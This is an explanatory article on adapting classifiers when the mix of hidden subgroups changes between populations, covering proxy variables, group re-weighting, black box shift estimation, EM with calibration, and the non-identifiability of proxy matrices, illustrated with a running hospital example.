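# Adapting a classifier when the mix of hidden groups changes, using proxies to estimate the mix

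## Why does a classifier fail when the mix of unseen groups changes?

A classifier predicts a label from recorded features, such as a disease from a patient's file. Developers fit it to labelled cases from one population, and other people then use it on another. If the two populations differ statistically, which is called distribution shift, a classifier that did well on the first may do badly on the second. One source of distribution shift is an unrecorded variable, such as which group each person belongs to. The two populations can contain the same groups in different proportions.

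*Adapting to Shifts in Latent Confounders using Observed Concepts and Proxies* (Kusner, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that predicts disease risk from health records, trained at hospital P and then used at hospital Q, where patients have a different mix of incomes. Income affects how doctors diagnose people, and so which label a given record receives. It also affects how often people can visit a hospital, and so what the record of someone with a given disease looks like. If the records omit income, the model averages over richer and poorer patients in hospital P's proportions, which are wrong for hospital Q.

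In *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025), a neural network that predicted public health insurance coverage from Nebraska census data lost an average of 13.7% in accuracy when applied to Louisiana. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) deliberately creates a hidden variable by leaving education out of a model trained in West Virginia. The remaining features relate to the label differently in Maryland because the two states have different levels of education. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) argues that missing variables and hidden confounders make such changes common in tabular data, whereas people tend to agree on an image's label wherever the image comes from.

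### The variables and the graph

X denotes the features and Y the label. The hidden group Z is a latent confounder, meaning an unrecorded variable that influences both, and here it takes a small number of values. P denotes the training population and Q the test population, where people use the model. P(Z=2) is therefore the share of group 2 in training, and Q(Z=2) is its share in the test population.

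A proxy, S, is a recorded variable that carries noisy information about Z. Kusner and colleagues suggest the region where a patient lives as a proxy for income. *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders* (Prashant, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) uses an example from the causal literature in which X is participation in a social services programme, Y is a child's cognitive ability, Z is the family's socioeconomic status, and the father's occupation and the family income together are S.

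A causal graph represents each variable as a point and each direct influence as an arrow. In the basic graph, three arrows leave Z, one each to X, Y and S. A fourth connects X and Y and may run either way, since some features cause the label (smoking and lung disease) and others result from it (disease and symptoms). No other arrow touches S, which means the graph assumes that S is conditionally independent of X and Y given Z. Region and diagnosis may well be correlated across all patients, but among patients of the same income group, region must give no further information about the file or the diagnosis. This is a strong assumption, and a single region with bad air would violate it.

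### Covariate shift, label shift and latent shift

We have to assume that something stays the same between hospitals, because otherwise the relation between features and labels could differ in any way. Two assumptions have dominated. One is covariate shift, in which the distribution of X changes but P(Y|X) = Q(Y|X). A hospital with older patients fits this assumption if the records include age and age is related to the disease in the same way at both hospitals. The standard remedy weights each training case by Q(x)/P(x), so that the training set resembles the test population. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) still treats differences between hospitals as covariate shift. It selects three target hospitals from eICU, a database of over 200,000 American intensive-care admissions, because their patients differ in age, race and ethnicity.

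Under label shift, the frequency of the label Y changes but the distribution of X given Y does not, so P(X|Y) = Q(X|Y). *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) is motivated by diagnosis. Diseases cause symptoms, so an epidemic changes how many people are ill without changing the symptoms of the illness. The method estimates the new label frequencies from an existing classifier's predictions on unlabelled test cases.

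Latent shift puts the change in Z instead. The group shares differ, P(Z) ≠ Q(Z), while everything conditional on the group stays put, so that P(X,Y,S|Z) = Q(X,Y,S|Z). The two older assumptions are special cases. If Z reaches Y only through X, the result is covariate shift, and if Z reaches X only through Y, it is label shift. When Z acts on both directly, neither holds in general. The reason is visible once P(Y|X) is split by group:

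$$P(Y\mid X)=\sum_z P(Y\mid X,z)\,P(z\mid X)$$

The first factor is the expert for group z, which is the prediction one would make if one knew the patient's group. It is the same at both hospitals. The second is the group posterior, the probability that a patient with these features belongs to group z. By Bayes' rule, this posterior is proportional to P(X|z)P(z), so it changes when the group's share changes. Swapping X and Y in the formula gives P(X|Y) as an average of P(X|Y,z) with weights P(z|Y), which depend on P(z) in the same way.

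Suppose, for example, that group 2 makes up 10% of patients at hospital P and 60% at hospital Q. Among patients with features x, the probability of disease is 0.9 in group 1 and 0.2 in group 2, and 20% of these patients at hospital P belong to group 2. A classifier fitted perfectly to hospital P therefore predicts 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. At hospital Q, group 2 is 6 times as common as at hospital P, and group 1 is only 0.44 times as common (these ratios, Q(z)/P(z), are the group weights w). The odds that a patient with features x belongs to group 2 therefore rise from 1:4 to 13.5:4, a probability of 0.77, and the correct prediction falls to 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 0.36. More training data from hospital P would not help, because it would only make the estimate of 0.76 more precise.

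Two hospitals can easily differ in ways that the latent shift assumption rules out. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* also examined a model that predicts readmission and traced much of its trouble to one feature, the number of emergency department encounters, which the two hospitals had extracted from their records differently. In that case P(X|Z) has changed, and a better estimate of the group mix would not fix the problem.

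### How far the standard corrections miss

Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies*, worked out the error that each standard assumption leaves behind under latent shift. Someone who believes in covariate shift carries P(Y|X) over to hospital Q, and the squared error is

$$\big(P(Y\mid X)-Q(Y\mid X)\big)^2=\Big(\sum_z P(Y\mid X,z)\,P(z\mid X)\Big[1-\frac{P(X)}{Q(X)}\,\frac{Q(z)}{P(z)}\Big]\Big)^2$$

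Each term multiplies the expert and the weight it received in training by the bracket, which measures how wrong that weight has become. In the bracket, Q(z)/P(z) is the group weight, and P(X)/Q(X), the relative frequency of these features in the two populations, keeps the new group probabilities summing to one. A positive bracket means that the old classifier counts the group too heavily. In the example, P(x)/Q(x) is 0.64, so the brackets are 0.71 for group 1 and −2.86 for group 2. The groups contribute 0.51 and −0.11, which add up to the gap of 0.40 between 0.76 and 0.36.

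With two groups the sum reduces to a product, the difference between the experts (0.7) times the change in the group posterior (0.57). The error is therefore zero wherever the experts agree, because it then makes no difference which group a patient belongs to. It is also zero wherever the features fully reveal the group, because the posterior is then 0 or 1 in both populations. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues write that the error is non-zero so long as both P(X) and P(Z) change, which is too strong. They know about the second case, and in their simulation they made sure that X did not fully reveal Z.

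Someone who believes in label shift instead multiplies P(Y|X) by Q(Y)/P(Y), the change in the label's frequency, and by P(X)/Q(X). The squared error becomes

$$\Big(\sum_z P(Y\mid X,z)\,P(z\mid X)\,\frac{P(X)}{Q(X)}\Big[\frac{Q(Y)}{P(Y)}-\frac{Q(z)}{P(z)}\Big]\Big)^2$$

Now the bracket compares the growth of the label with the growth of each group. All the brackets are zero only if every group grew by the same factor. Because the shares sum to one, that factor must be 1, which means there was no shift. But the error can also disappear when some brackets are not zero, because positive and negative terms can cancel in the sum, and under true label shift they cancel completely. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues' conclusion that the error disappears only without a shift is therefore again slightly too strong.

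The label-shift correction can look better than it is when errors nearly cancel. Suppose the disease rates of 0.9 and 0.2 hold within the groups at every x. The overall rate then falls from 83% at hospital P to 48% at hospital Q, and the correction, once rescaled so that its probabilities sum to one, changes the 0.76 to 0.37, which is almost right. But for a patient whose features occur only in group 1, the original prediction of 0.90 is correct at both hospitals, and the correction lowers it to 0.63. This happens because the correction applies the same ratio per label to every patient, while the change needed depends on x.

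Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also ran the comparison on simulated data in which one group's share rose from 10% to 90%. They scored models by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Chance is 0.5.

| Model | AUROC in the test population |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.686 |
| Covariate-shift weighting | 0.327 |
| Label-shift weighting, using the true label frequencies | 0.685 |
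| Re-weighting by group, with the groups visible in training | 0.917 |
| Trained on labelled test-population data | 0.919 |

The experiment uses parameters chosen to make ordinary training fail, so the table shows how large the failure can be but not how common it is. Covariate-shift correction did worse than no correction, which the error formula doesn't explain, because weighting by Q(x)/P(x) leaves P(Y|X) unchanged at each x. Unstable weights are a more likely cause, since the score had a standard deviation of 0.135 over ten training runs.

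There is less evidence from real hospitals. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) cites earlier work in which several state-of-the-art methods for handling shift failed to improve predictions of in-hospital death across the eICU hospitals. Hidden groups could explain this failure, but so could inconsistent records or small samples.

### A group has to occur in training

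Every method in this literature requires a support condition, which is that P(z) > 0 whenever Q(z) > 0. *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation* (Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues, 2024) compares it to the positivity assumption in causal inference. If hospital Q serves a third group that never appeared at hospital P, the training data don't show how features and label go together in that group, so there is no expert to give more weight to. Computing the group's weight would also require dividing by zero.

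Prashant and colleagues consider a variant with several training hospitals, or domains D, of which only one has labels. The support condition then applies only to the labelled hospital, because unlabelled files from the others can help to tell the groups apart but not to learn how to predict the label within a group. Even a group that makes up one training case in a thousand satisfies the condition, though few people would trust an expert fitted to so few cases.

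### When the test cases become available

Adapting to a new mix requires some information about it, and methods differ in when they require that information. In unsupervised domain adaptation, unlabelled test cases are available during training. Tsai and colleagues work in this setting, and their method requires both the features and the proxy for these test cases.

Prashant and colleagues call their problem "out-of-distribution" generalisation and distinguish it from domain adaptation because no test features are available during training. At deployment, however, their method needs a batch of test cases to estimate the group weights from their features. One patient's features are not enough to estimate that 60% of the hospital's patients belong to group 2. The two settings are therefore similar. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, who present their work as domain adaptation, point out that their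 formula can also be adapted to a new population without retraining, by plugging in new group weights.

If test cases never become available as a group, the developer can't estimate the mix and has to choose one predictor for all populations. In the example, the right prediction at x could then be anything from 0.2 to 0.9, depending on the mix. Methods that look for a rule that stays stable across environments, or that guard against poor performance on the worst-off group, address this case.

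### Where the idea came from

Epidemiologists encountered this problem first, in the form of misclassified confounders. Greenland showed in *The effect of misclassification in the presence of covariates* (1980) that adjusting for a confounder recorded with error only partly controls for its influence. In the running example, suppose S=1 has probability 0.2 in group 1 and 0.8 in group 2. Group 1 is so much larger at hospital P that fewer than a third of the patients there with S=1 belong to group 2, so treating S as if it were Z mixes the groups again.

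Known error rates, however, allow an exact correction. If 56% of patients at hospital Q have S=1, group 2 must make up 60% of the hospital's patients, because 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.56. Greenland and Lash gave a general matrix version of this arithmetic in 2008, and Pearl (2012), in *On Measurement Bias in Causal Inference*, restated it in terms of causal graphs. The table of probabilities P(S=s|Z=z) is the proxy matrix M. If M is invertible, its inverse converts the joint distribution of X, Y and S into the joint distribution of X, Y and Z, even though each individual's group stays uncertain. Pearl also noted that the correction increases sampling noise and that a wrong table gives a biased answer however large the sample.

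The table of error rates usually had to come from an outside study. Kuroki and Pearl (2014), in *Measurement bias and effect restoration in causal inference*, found conditions under which the data alone are enough. Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016), in *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder*, proved that two suitable proxies can determine a causal effect even when the error rates are unknown. Tchetgen Tchetgen, Ying and Cui (2020), in *An Introduction to Proximal Causal Learning*, built a general framework that treats recorded covariates as, at best, proxies for the true confounders.

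All this work concerned causal effects, meaning what would happen to Y if someone set X. Kusner and colleagues applied it to prediction in a 2022 ICML workshop paper. They note that prediction is harder because a causal effect corresponds to one particular mix, in which every x has the same group shares as the training population, whereas an adapted classifier has to handle whatever mix hospital Q has. Their method needs a proxy and a concept C, a recorded variable through which X affects Y within each group. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues extended the method to continuous variables. Prashant and colleagues kept the plan of estimating the distribution of Z and then adapting the classifier, but tried to do this with a single proxy. Tsai and colleagues avoided estimating Z by using bridge functions that link the proxy directly to the label.

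*Transferring Causal Effects using Proxies* (2025) applies the latent shift assumption to causal effects. *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* (Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies so crude that several groups produce exactly the same readings.

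## If the groups were recorded in training, how would the classifier be adapted?

Suppose hospital P recorded each patient's income group but hospital Q did not. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues point out that this can easily happen when the groups are sensitive demographic categories, which developers may have for the training data but lack at deployment. Because Z is observed at hospital P, ordinary supervised learning gives both the expert for each group, P(Y|x,z), and the group posterior, P(z|x). Only the mix at hospital Q is missing. Two-step methods for an unrecorded Z finish with the same calculation, so it helps to do this easier case first.

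### The re-weighting formula

We want Q(Y|x), the probability of the label at hospital Q for a patient with features x. Splitting it by group takes no assumptions, only the law of total probability:

$$Q(Y\mid x)=\sum_z Q(Y\mid x,z)\,Q(z\mid x)$$

Under latent shift, Q(Y|x,z) = P(Y|x,z), so the experts from hospital P carry over. That leaves the group posterior at hospital Q. Bayes' rule gives the first equality below, and latent shift gives the second, because it implies Q(x|z) = P(x|z):

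$$Q(z\mid x)=\frac{Q(x\mid z)\,Q(z)}{Q(x)}=\frac{P(x\mid z)\,Q(z)}{Q(x)}$$

Bayes' rule at hospital P then gives P(x|z) = P(z|x)P(x)/P(z). This step divides by P(z), so it needs the support condition. Putting the pieces together, with w_z = Q(z)/P(z):

$$Q(Y\mid x)=\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\sum_z P(Y\mid x,z)\,P(z\mid x)\,w_z\;\propto\;\sum_z P(Y\mid x,z)\,P(z\mid x)\,w_z$$

The factor P(x)/Q(x) is the same for every label, so there is no need to estimate it. The label probabilities must sum to one, and dividing by the sum of P(z|x)w_z over the groups ensures this. The derivation uses neither the proxy nor the direction of the arrow between X and Y.

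The running example looks like this:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share at hospital P | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Share at hospital Q | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Group weight w | 0.444 | 6 |
| Group posterior at P, given x | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Posterior times weight | 0.356 | 1.2 |
| Group posterior at Q, given x | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| Probability of disease, given x and the group | 0.9 | 0.2 |

The fifth row sums to 1.556, and dividing it by that sum gives the posteriors in the sixth row. Averaging the last row, weighted by these posteriors, gives the prediction of 0.36, as before. The sum equals Q(x)/P(x), so patients with these features are 56% more common at hospital Q.

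A similar correction for labels is much older. In *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002) multiply each label's probability by the ratio of its new frequency to its old one, then rescale the results to sum to one. They already call the formula well known. Under latent shift, the same operation applies to the group posterior, and the experts then turn the new posterior into a prediction.

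### Adjusting the output or retraining

The weights can also be applied during training. Lipton and colleagues train a new classifier in which each case counts in proportion to the weight of its label. With recorded groups, each case would instead count in proportion to the weight of its group, so a group-2 patient from hospital P would count 6 times and a group-1 patient 0.444 times. The weighted training set has the same distribution as hospital Q, so a single model fitted to it estimates Q(Y|x) directly, without separate experts.

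Weighting makes the fit less precise, because a few heavily weighted patients dominate it. Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, proved an error bound for classifiers trained this way, with a term that grows with the average squared weight. That average is 3.8 in the example, so 1,000 weighted patients give about as much precision as 265 unweighted ones. Training separate experts doesn't avoid the shortage of data, since the expert for group 2 learns from only 100 of the 1,000 patients. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, add that weighted training may be problematic for overparameterised neural networks, which have more than enough parameters to fit every training case. Such a network can fit the heavily weighted cases without losing much accuracy on the lightly weighted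 ones, so the weights may have little effect.

The bigger practical difference is that a classifier trained with hospital Q's weights has to be retrained for a third hospital, while separate experts and a group posterior need only new weights. If group 2 makes up 20% of the third hospital's patients, the weights are 0.889 and 2, the group-2 posterior at x is 0.36, and the prediction is 0.65. Prashant and colleagues' classifier works this way. It is a mixture of experts, a model that averages several predictors using weights that depend on x (the gate). Their gate is the group posterior, which they have to infer because their Z is hidden even in training. For a new population, they re-weight the gate and leave the experts unchanged.

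### Estimating the weights with a detector

The weights depend on Q(Z), but hospital Q did not record Z. Lipton and colleagues' black box shift estimation avoids the need for those records by using any fixed function of the features. They designed it for labels, but Alabdulmohsin and colleagues observed that the argument works equally well for groups.

Take a detector that reads a patient's file and flags the patient as probably belonging to group 2. At hospital P, where the true groups are on record, it flags 80% of group 2 and 10% of group 1. These rates also hold at hospital Q, because the flag depends only on x and the distribution of x within each group has not changed. Now run the detector on hospital Q's files, and suppose that it flags 52% of them. If q is the share of group 2, then

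$$0.8\,q+0.1\,(1-q)=0.52$$

and so 0.7q = 0.42 and q = 0.6. Dividing the new shares by the old ones gives the weights 0.444 and 6. The raw flag rate would have been a poor estimate of the share at either hospital. At hospital P the detector flags 17% of patients, although group 2 makes up only 10%.

For k groups and a detector with k possible outputs, this becomes a linear system. Let A be the confusion matrix, whose entries A_{iz} = P(f(X)=i, Z=z) say how often output i and group z occur together at hospital P, and let r_i be the frequency of output i at hospital Q. Then

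$$A\,w=r,\qquad \hat w=\hat A^{-1}\hat r$$

where the hats mark estimates from samples. In the example, the row of A for flagged patients is (0.09, 0.08), and 0.09 × 0.444 + 0.08 × 6 = 0.52, as it should be. Lipton and colleagues proved that the estimate converges to the true weights as both samples grow, provided that label shift holds, every class in the test population occurs in training, and A is invertible.

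Invertibility is a weak requirement. The detector can be biased and inaccurate, and its probabilities can be badly off. It could even flag mostly group 1, the wrong group, because the equation uses the detector's actual rates. It is useless only when it flags both groups at the same rate, because the flag rate at hospital Q would then be the same for every mix. With more groups, the method fails when one group's output rates are a weighted combination of the others'.

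The method also works with features of any number of dimensions, because the detector reduces each file to one of k outputs. Kernel mean matching, an earlier method, compares the distributions of the features themselves, and Lipton and colleagues could not run it on more than about 8,000 cases.

The detector's rates must be measured on patients it was not fitted to, or they will look too good. If the detector appeared to flag 90% of group 2 and 5% of group 1, the same 52% would imply a share of 55% instead of 60%. Lipton and colleagues therefore split the labelled data in half, fit the detector on one half and measured A on the other. They also suggest that with plenty of data one might use all of it for both purposes and accept a small bias, though they could not say how large it would be.

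### How a weak detector inflates the errors

Solving for q means dividing by 0.7, the difference between the two flag rates, so any error in the observed 52% is also divided by 0.7. A detector that flags 30% of group 2 and 20% of group 1 would also give the right answer with unlimited data, but the errors would be divided by 0.1.

Suppose hospital Q supplies 400 files and the detector's rates are known exactly. With the good detector, the flag rate has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, which becomes 3.6 points in the estimated share. A 95% interval for the share then runs from about 53% to 67%, and the prediction for our patient ranges from 0.40 to 0.33. With the weak detector, the standard error of the share is 22 points, so the interval runs from 17% to more than 100%, and the prediction ranges from 0.68 to 0.20. Matching the good detector's precision with the weak one would take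 about 15,000 files.

The rates are not known exactly either. If hospital P measures them on 1,000 patients, only 100 of those patients belong to group 2, so the 80% rate has a standard error of 4 points. That adds an error of 3.4 points to the share, almost as much as the noise from the 400 test files.

Lipton and colleagues give a general bound. With n labelled cases for estimating A, m test cases and k groups, the following holds with high probability for some constant c:

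$$\|\hat w-w\|^2\le\frac{c}{\sigma_{\min}^2}\left(\frac{\|w\|^2\log n}{n}+\frac{k\log m}{m}\right)$$

Here σ_min is the smallest singular value of A, the smallest factor by which A can scale a change in the weights. If it is small, two very different sets of weights can produce almost the same outputs at hospital Q, and a little noise is enough to mistake one set for the other. σ_min is 0.077 for the good detector and 0.012 for the weak one. Because the bound on the squared error depends on the square of σ_min, it is about 41 times larger for the weak detector. Even a perfect detector reaches only 0.1, because σ_min then equals the training share of the rarest group. Developers who can choose whom to include in the training data should therefore aim for equal shares, as Lipton and colleagues recommend.

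The bound is better for showing what affects the error than for predicting its size. It requires n to exceed 80 log n/σ_min², which for the good detector means about 160,000 labelled patients, whereas the calculation above suggests that a few thousand would be enough. But estimating σ_min requires only the training data, and Lipton and colleagues suggest choosing the detector with the largest σ_min.

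If no available detector can distinguish two groups, we can merge them and still estimate the shares of the remaining groups, but we learn only the merged pair's combined share. Unless the two groups' experts agree, the adapted prediction still depends on how that share is divided between the two groups, which we don't know.

### Shrinking the weights when data are scarce

Inverting a noisy matrix can produce impossible estimates. If the detector flagged 8% of hospital Q's patients, for example, the estimated share of group 2 would be −3%. Lipton and colleagues set negative weights to zero, because retraining with a negative weight would reward the classifier for its mistakes. If the estimated σ_min falls below a chosen threshold, they make no correction and set all the weights to one.

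Azizzadenesheli and colleagues replaced this switch with something more gradual. They write the weights as w = 1 + θ, so that θ measures the departure from no shift, and estimate it by minimising

$$\|\hat A\theta-\hat b\|_2+\Delta\|\theta\|_2,\qquad \hat b=\hat r-\hat A\mathbf 1$$

The first term fits θ to the change in the detector's outputs, and the second penalises large shifts. The penalty Δ reflects how uncertain the confusion matrix is. The penalty is left unsquared because squaring it would pull large, genuine shifts too far towards zero. The final weights are 1 + λθ̂, with λ between 0 (ignore the estimate) and 1 (trust it fully). With λ = 0.5 and an accurate estimate, the running example would get weights of 0.72 and 3.5 and a prediction of 0.52, between the uncorrected 0.76 and the correct 0.36.

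Their error bound for θ̂ still has σ_min in the denominator, so regularisation can't make up for an uninformative detector. But the bound no longer requires a minimum sample size, and it improves on the earlier one by a factor of k. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, two standard sets of small images, with artificially changed label frequencies, partial weights raised accuracy by at least 10% over both full weights and no weights when test cases were few. Shrinkage still relies on the shift being moderate. If a hospital's mix has changed from 10% to 60%, pulling the weights towards one leaves part of the original error in place.

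### Maximum likelihood and calibration

A flag discards information, because a patient who almost certainly belongs to group 2 counts the same as one who barely crosses the threshold. Saerens and colleagues use the probabilities themselves. Their procedure is an instance of expectation-maximisation (EM), a general algorithm for fitting models with unobserved variables. Translated from labels to groups, it goes as follows:

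1. Start with the training shares, P(z), as a guess at the test shares.
2. Use the re-weighting formula with the current guess to compute each test patient's group posterior.
3. Average these posteriors over all test patients to get a new guess, and return to step 2 until the shares stop changing.

Suppose for now that the flag is the only feature. At hospital P, 47% of flagged patients and 2.4% of unflagged patients belong to group 2. Averaging these percentages over hospital Q's patients, 52% of whom are flagged, gives a group 2 share of 26%. Recomputing the two percentages with this new share and averaging again gives 42%. Further repetitions give 51%, then 55%, and the sequence settles at 60%, the same share the linear equation gave.

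What the algorithm climbs towards is the set of weights under which the test patients' features are most probable. It maximises the average over test patients of

$$\log\sum_z P(z\mid x)\,w_z$$

Saerens and colleagues warned that EM might get stuck at a local maximum. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019), by Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, proved that the objective is concave, so any local maximum is a global one.

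Saerens and colleagues tested both approaches on three medical datasets. They trained neural networks on 50 cases of each class and applied them to test sets in which one class made up 20%.

| Dataset | Share by EM | Share by confusion matrix | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, EM | Accuracy, confusion matrix | Accuracy, true shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24.8% | 31.3% | 67.4% | 76.3% | 74.4% | 78.3% |
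| Breast cancer | 18.0% | 26.2% | 91.3% | 92.0% | 92.1% | 92.6% |
| Liver disorders | 24.6% | 21.5% | 68.0% | 75.7% | 75.5% | 79.1% |

EM estimated the share better on two of the three, but accuracy hardly depended on the choice of method. Even the estimate of 31% for diabetes raised accuracy by 7 points. But accuracy depends only on which class is judged more probable, so it can be high even when the probabilities are wrong. Correcting when there was no shift lowered accuracy by about 0.1 points on an artificial dataset. Saerens and colleagues therefore recommend first using a likelihood-ratio test to check whether the test data fit the new shares significantly better than the old ones.

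The weakness of maximum likelihood is that it assumes the model's probabilities are correct. Suppose the model gives flagged patients a 30% chance of belonging to group 2 when the true chance is 47%, and gives unflagged patients 5% when the true chance is 2.4%. EM then estimates group 2's share at 82%, and more test patients won't correct the error. The confusion matrix method would still find the true share of 60%, because it measures how the model's outputs relate to the groups.

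The remedy is to calibrate the group posterior, so that among all training-population patients who receive a given set of group probabilities, the groups occur in those proportions. Garg and colleagues proved that maximum likelihood converges to the true weights if the model is calibrated and its confusion matrix, computed from the probabilities, is invertible. They also gave an example in which the error vanishes only if the model is calibrated. Neural networks are often poorly calibrated, but developers can adjust their outputs after training, using held-out cases. Alexandari and colleagues favour bias-corrected calibration, which can make all of a network's probabilities more or less extreme and also raise or lower each class's probability separately. Maximum likelihood with this calibration beat both black box shift estimation and its regularised version across their datasets, but according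 to Garg and colleagues' account, it did worse than black box shift estimation without the calibration.

Garg and colleagues also explained why calibrated maximum likelihood is more accurate than the confusion matrix methods. Its squared error was 2 to 10 times lower, depending on the size of the shift, but this advantage disappeared when they gave it only the coarse information in a confusion matrix. So the gain comes from the graded probabilities and has little to do with the likelihood itself. This agrees with the flag example, where both methods gave 60%.

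Their error bound has two parts. One shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of test cases, and the other is proportional to the calibration error and doesn't shrink with m. Both are divided by a quantity that is analogous to σ_min and is small when the model can barely tell the groups apart. If a developer already has many test files, the held-out training cases used for calibration may therefore matter more than additional files from hospital Q.

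### Improvements since 2025

Recent work has kept these two families of estimators and focused on uncertainty, contamination and data that arrive over time. All of it concerns labels, but it should carry over to recorded groups, as black box shift estimation does. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) still describes EM with bias-corrected calibration as the best performer in practice. It also stresses that the classifier has to be reasonably accurate to begin with, a condition that later papers rarely mention.

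The most useful addition for a hospital with few files comes from Li, Han and Ma (2026), in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*. They put a confidence interval around every entry of the confusion matrix and every output frequency in the test data, and keep all the weights that are compatible with these intervals. If underlines and overlines mark the lower and upper ends, the region is

$$\overline A\,w\ge\underline r,\qquad \underline A\,w\le\overline r,\qquad w\ge 0$$

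Linear programming then finds the smallest and largest possible value of each weight. An earlier method carried the intervals through each step of inverting the matrix, which widened them every time. Li and colleagues proved that their intervals are never wider than that method's. In the running example, if the data only show that the detector flags 75% to 85% of group 2, 7% to 13% of group 1 and 47% to 57% of hospital Q's patients, then group 2's share is between 47% and 74%, and the prediction at x is between 0.30 and 0.43.

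Li and colleagues measured the effect of ignoring this uncertainty on prediction sets, which are lists of labels meant to include the true one 90% of the time. With 100 cases from each population, sets based on the estimated weights fell clearly short of 90%, even though the estimates were right on average. Sets that allowed for the whole region stayed above 90% but were larger. On street images, with Singapore for training and Boston for testing, even sets based on the true label weights fell short of 90%, probably because the cities differ in more than how often each kind of object appears. The wider regions happened to make up for that discrepancy, but they shrink as data accumulate, so they offer less protection when the estimates look more precise.

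*Robust Label Shift Quantification* (2025) proves convergence rates for a family of estimators that includes maximum likelihood, and shows that they tolerate some outliers and contamination in the data. Hu and Barria (2025), in *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors*, address a mix that keeps changing. They combine EM with a prior distribution over the shares and learn that prior from the data. They also offer an online version that updates with each new batch of cases. They find that faster convergence makes the online estimate less accurate, so a hospital whose patients change with the seasons would have to give up some accuracy to keep its estimate current.

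## What can a single proxy reveal about the hidden groups?

If hospital P did not record the groups either, a developer can't train the experts or the group posterior directly, and can't measure how often a detector flags each group. The training data do still contain a proxy reading S for every patient. Because S is independent of X given Z, its distribution among patients with features x is

$$P(S=s\mid x)=\sum_z P(z\mid x)\,M_{zs},\qquad M_{zs}=P(S=s\mid Z=z)$$

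The developer can estimate the left-hand side with any well-calibrated classifier that predicts S from x. The group posterior and the proxy matrix M on the right-hand side are both unknown. To recover the groups, the developer has to factorise the left-hand side into a group posterior and a matrix.

### Many factorisations fit equally well

Suppose that in the running example the probability of belonging to group 2 ranges from 0.05 for some patients to 0.95 for others. S=1 has probability 0.2 in group 1 and 0.8 in group 2, so P(S=1|x) = 0.2 + 0.6 P(Z=2|x), which ranges from 0.23 to 0.77. Someone who doesn't know the true matrix could pick any a up to 0.23 and any b from 0.77 upwards as the probabilities of S=1 in the two groups. Setting

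$$P(Z=2\mid x)=\frac{P(S=1\mid x)-a}{b-a}$$

then gives every patient a valid probability, and the product reproduces P(S|x) exactly. Here are three of the possible choices:

| P(S=1) in groups 1 and 2 | Range of group-2 posteriors | Posterior at our x | Share of group 2 at hospital P | Weight of group 2 at hospital Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.8 (true) | 0.05 to 0.95 | 0.20 | 10% | 6 |
| 0.23 and 0.77 (tighter) | 0 to 1 | 0.17 | 5.6% | 11 |
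| 0 and 1 (trivial) | 0.23 to 0.77 | 0.32 | 26% | 2.2 |

Using the trivial matrix means treating the proxy as the group. The last column is based on 56% of hospital Q's patients having S=1. Across all permitted values of a and b, group 2's share at hospital P ranges from 4% to 34%, and a larger sample of features and proxy readings would not narrow this range.

Katz-Samuels, Blanchard and Scott (2017), in *Decontamination of Mutual Contamination Models*, proved that the problem is general. They start from several observed distributions, each an unknown mixture of the same unknown base distributions. Here, the observed distributions are those of X at each value of S, and the base distributions are those of X in each group. When there are as many observed distributions as base ones, one solution is always to treat the observed distributions as the base ones. If at least two observed distributions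 differ, and one of them mixes all the base distributions, there are infinitely many other solutions. We can construct them by moving the one that mixes them all slightly further away from a different observed distribution, which still leaves a valid distribution, and using the result as a base distribution.

Getting similar answers from repeated fits of a model does not show which factorisation is right. In *A Causal Bootstrap for Diverse Image Generation under Unobserved Confounding*, Chen, Ruan and Zhang (2026) trained a causal image model repeatedly from different random starting points, on images where a hidden variable influenced both a digit and its background colour. The estimated causal effects clustered near one value, although the data were compatible with a much wider range.

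### Using a known proxy matrix

If an outside study supplies M, the ambiguity disappears. Greenland and Lash's matrix adjustment handles this case, and Pearl writes out the inverse for two groups. Let δ be the probability of S=1 in group 1, and ε the probability that a group-2 patient does not have S=1. Then

$$P(Z=2\mid x)=\frac{P(S=1\mid x)-\delta}{1-\delta-\varepsilon}$$

For our patient, P(S=1|x) is 0.32, and the formula gives (0.32 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.2, as it should.

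It matters that the outside study measures P(S|Z) rather than P(Z|S). Pearl considers P(S|Z) more reliable and more likely to carry over to another setting. In the running example, for instance, M is the same at both hospitals, but the share of patients with S=1 who belong to group 2 is 31% at hospital P and 86% at hospital Q.

The data can sometimes show that a matrix is wrong. If the study had reported 0.3 and 0.8, patients with P(S=1|x) = 0.23 would get a group-2 probability of −0.14. Pearl notes that such impossible values mean the matrix and the data are incompatible under the assumed graph. But this check only catches a matrix if some P(S=1|x) falls outside the range between its two values. The trivial matrix and all the other rows of the table above pass.

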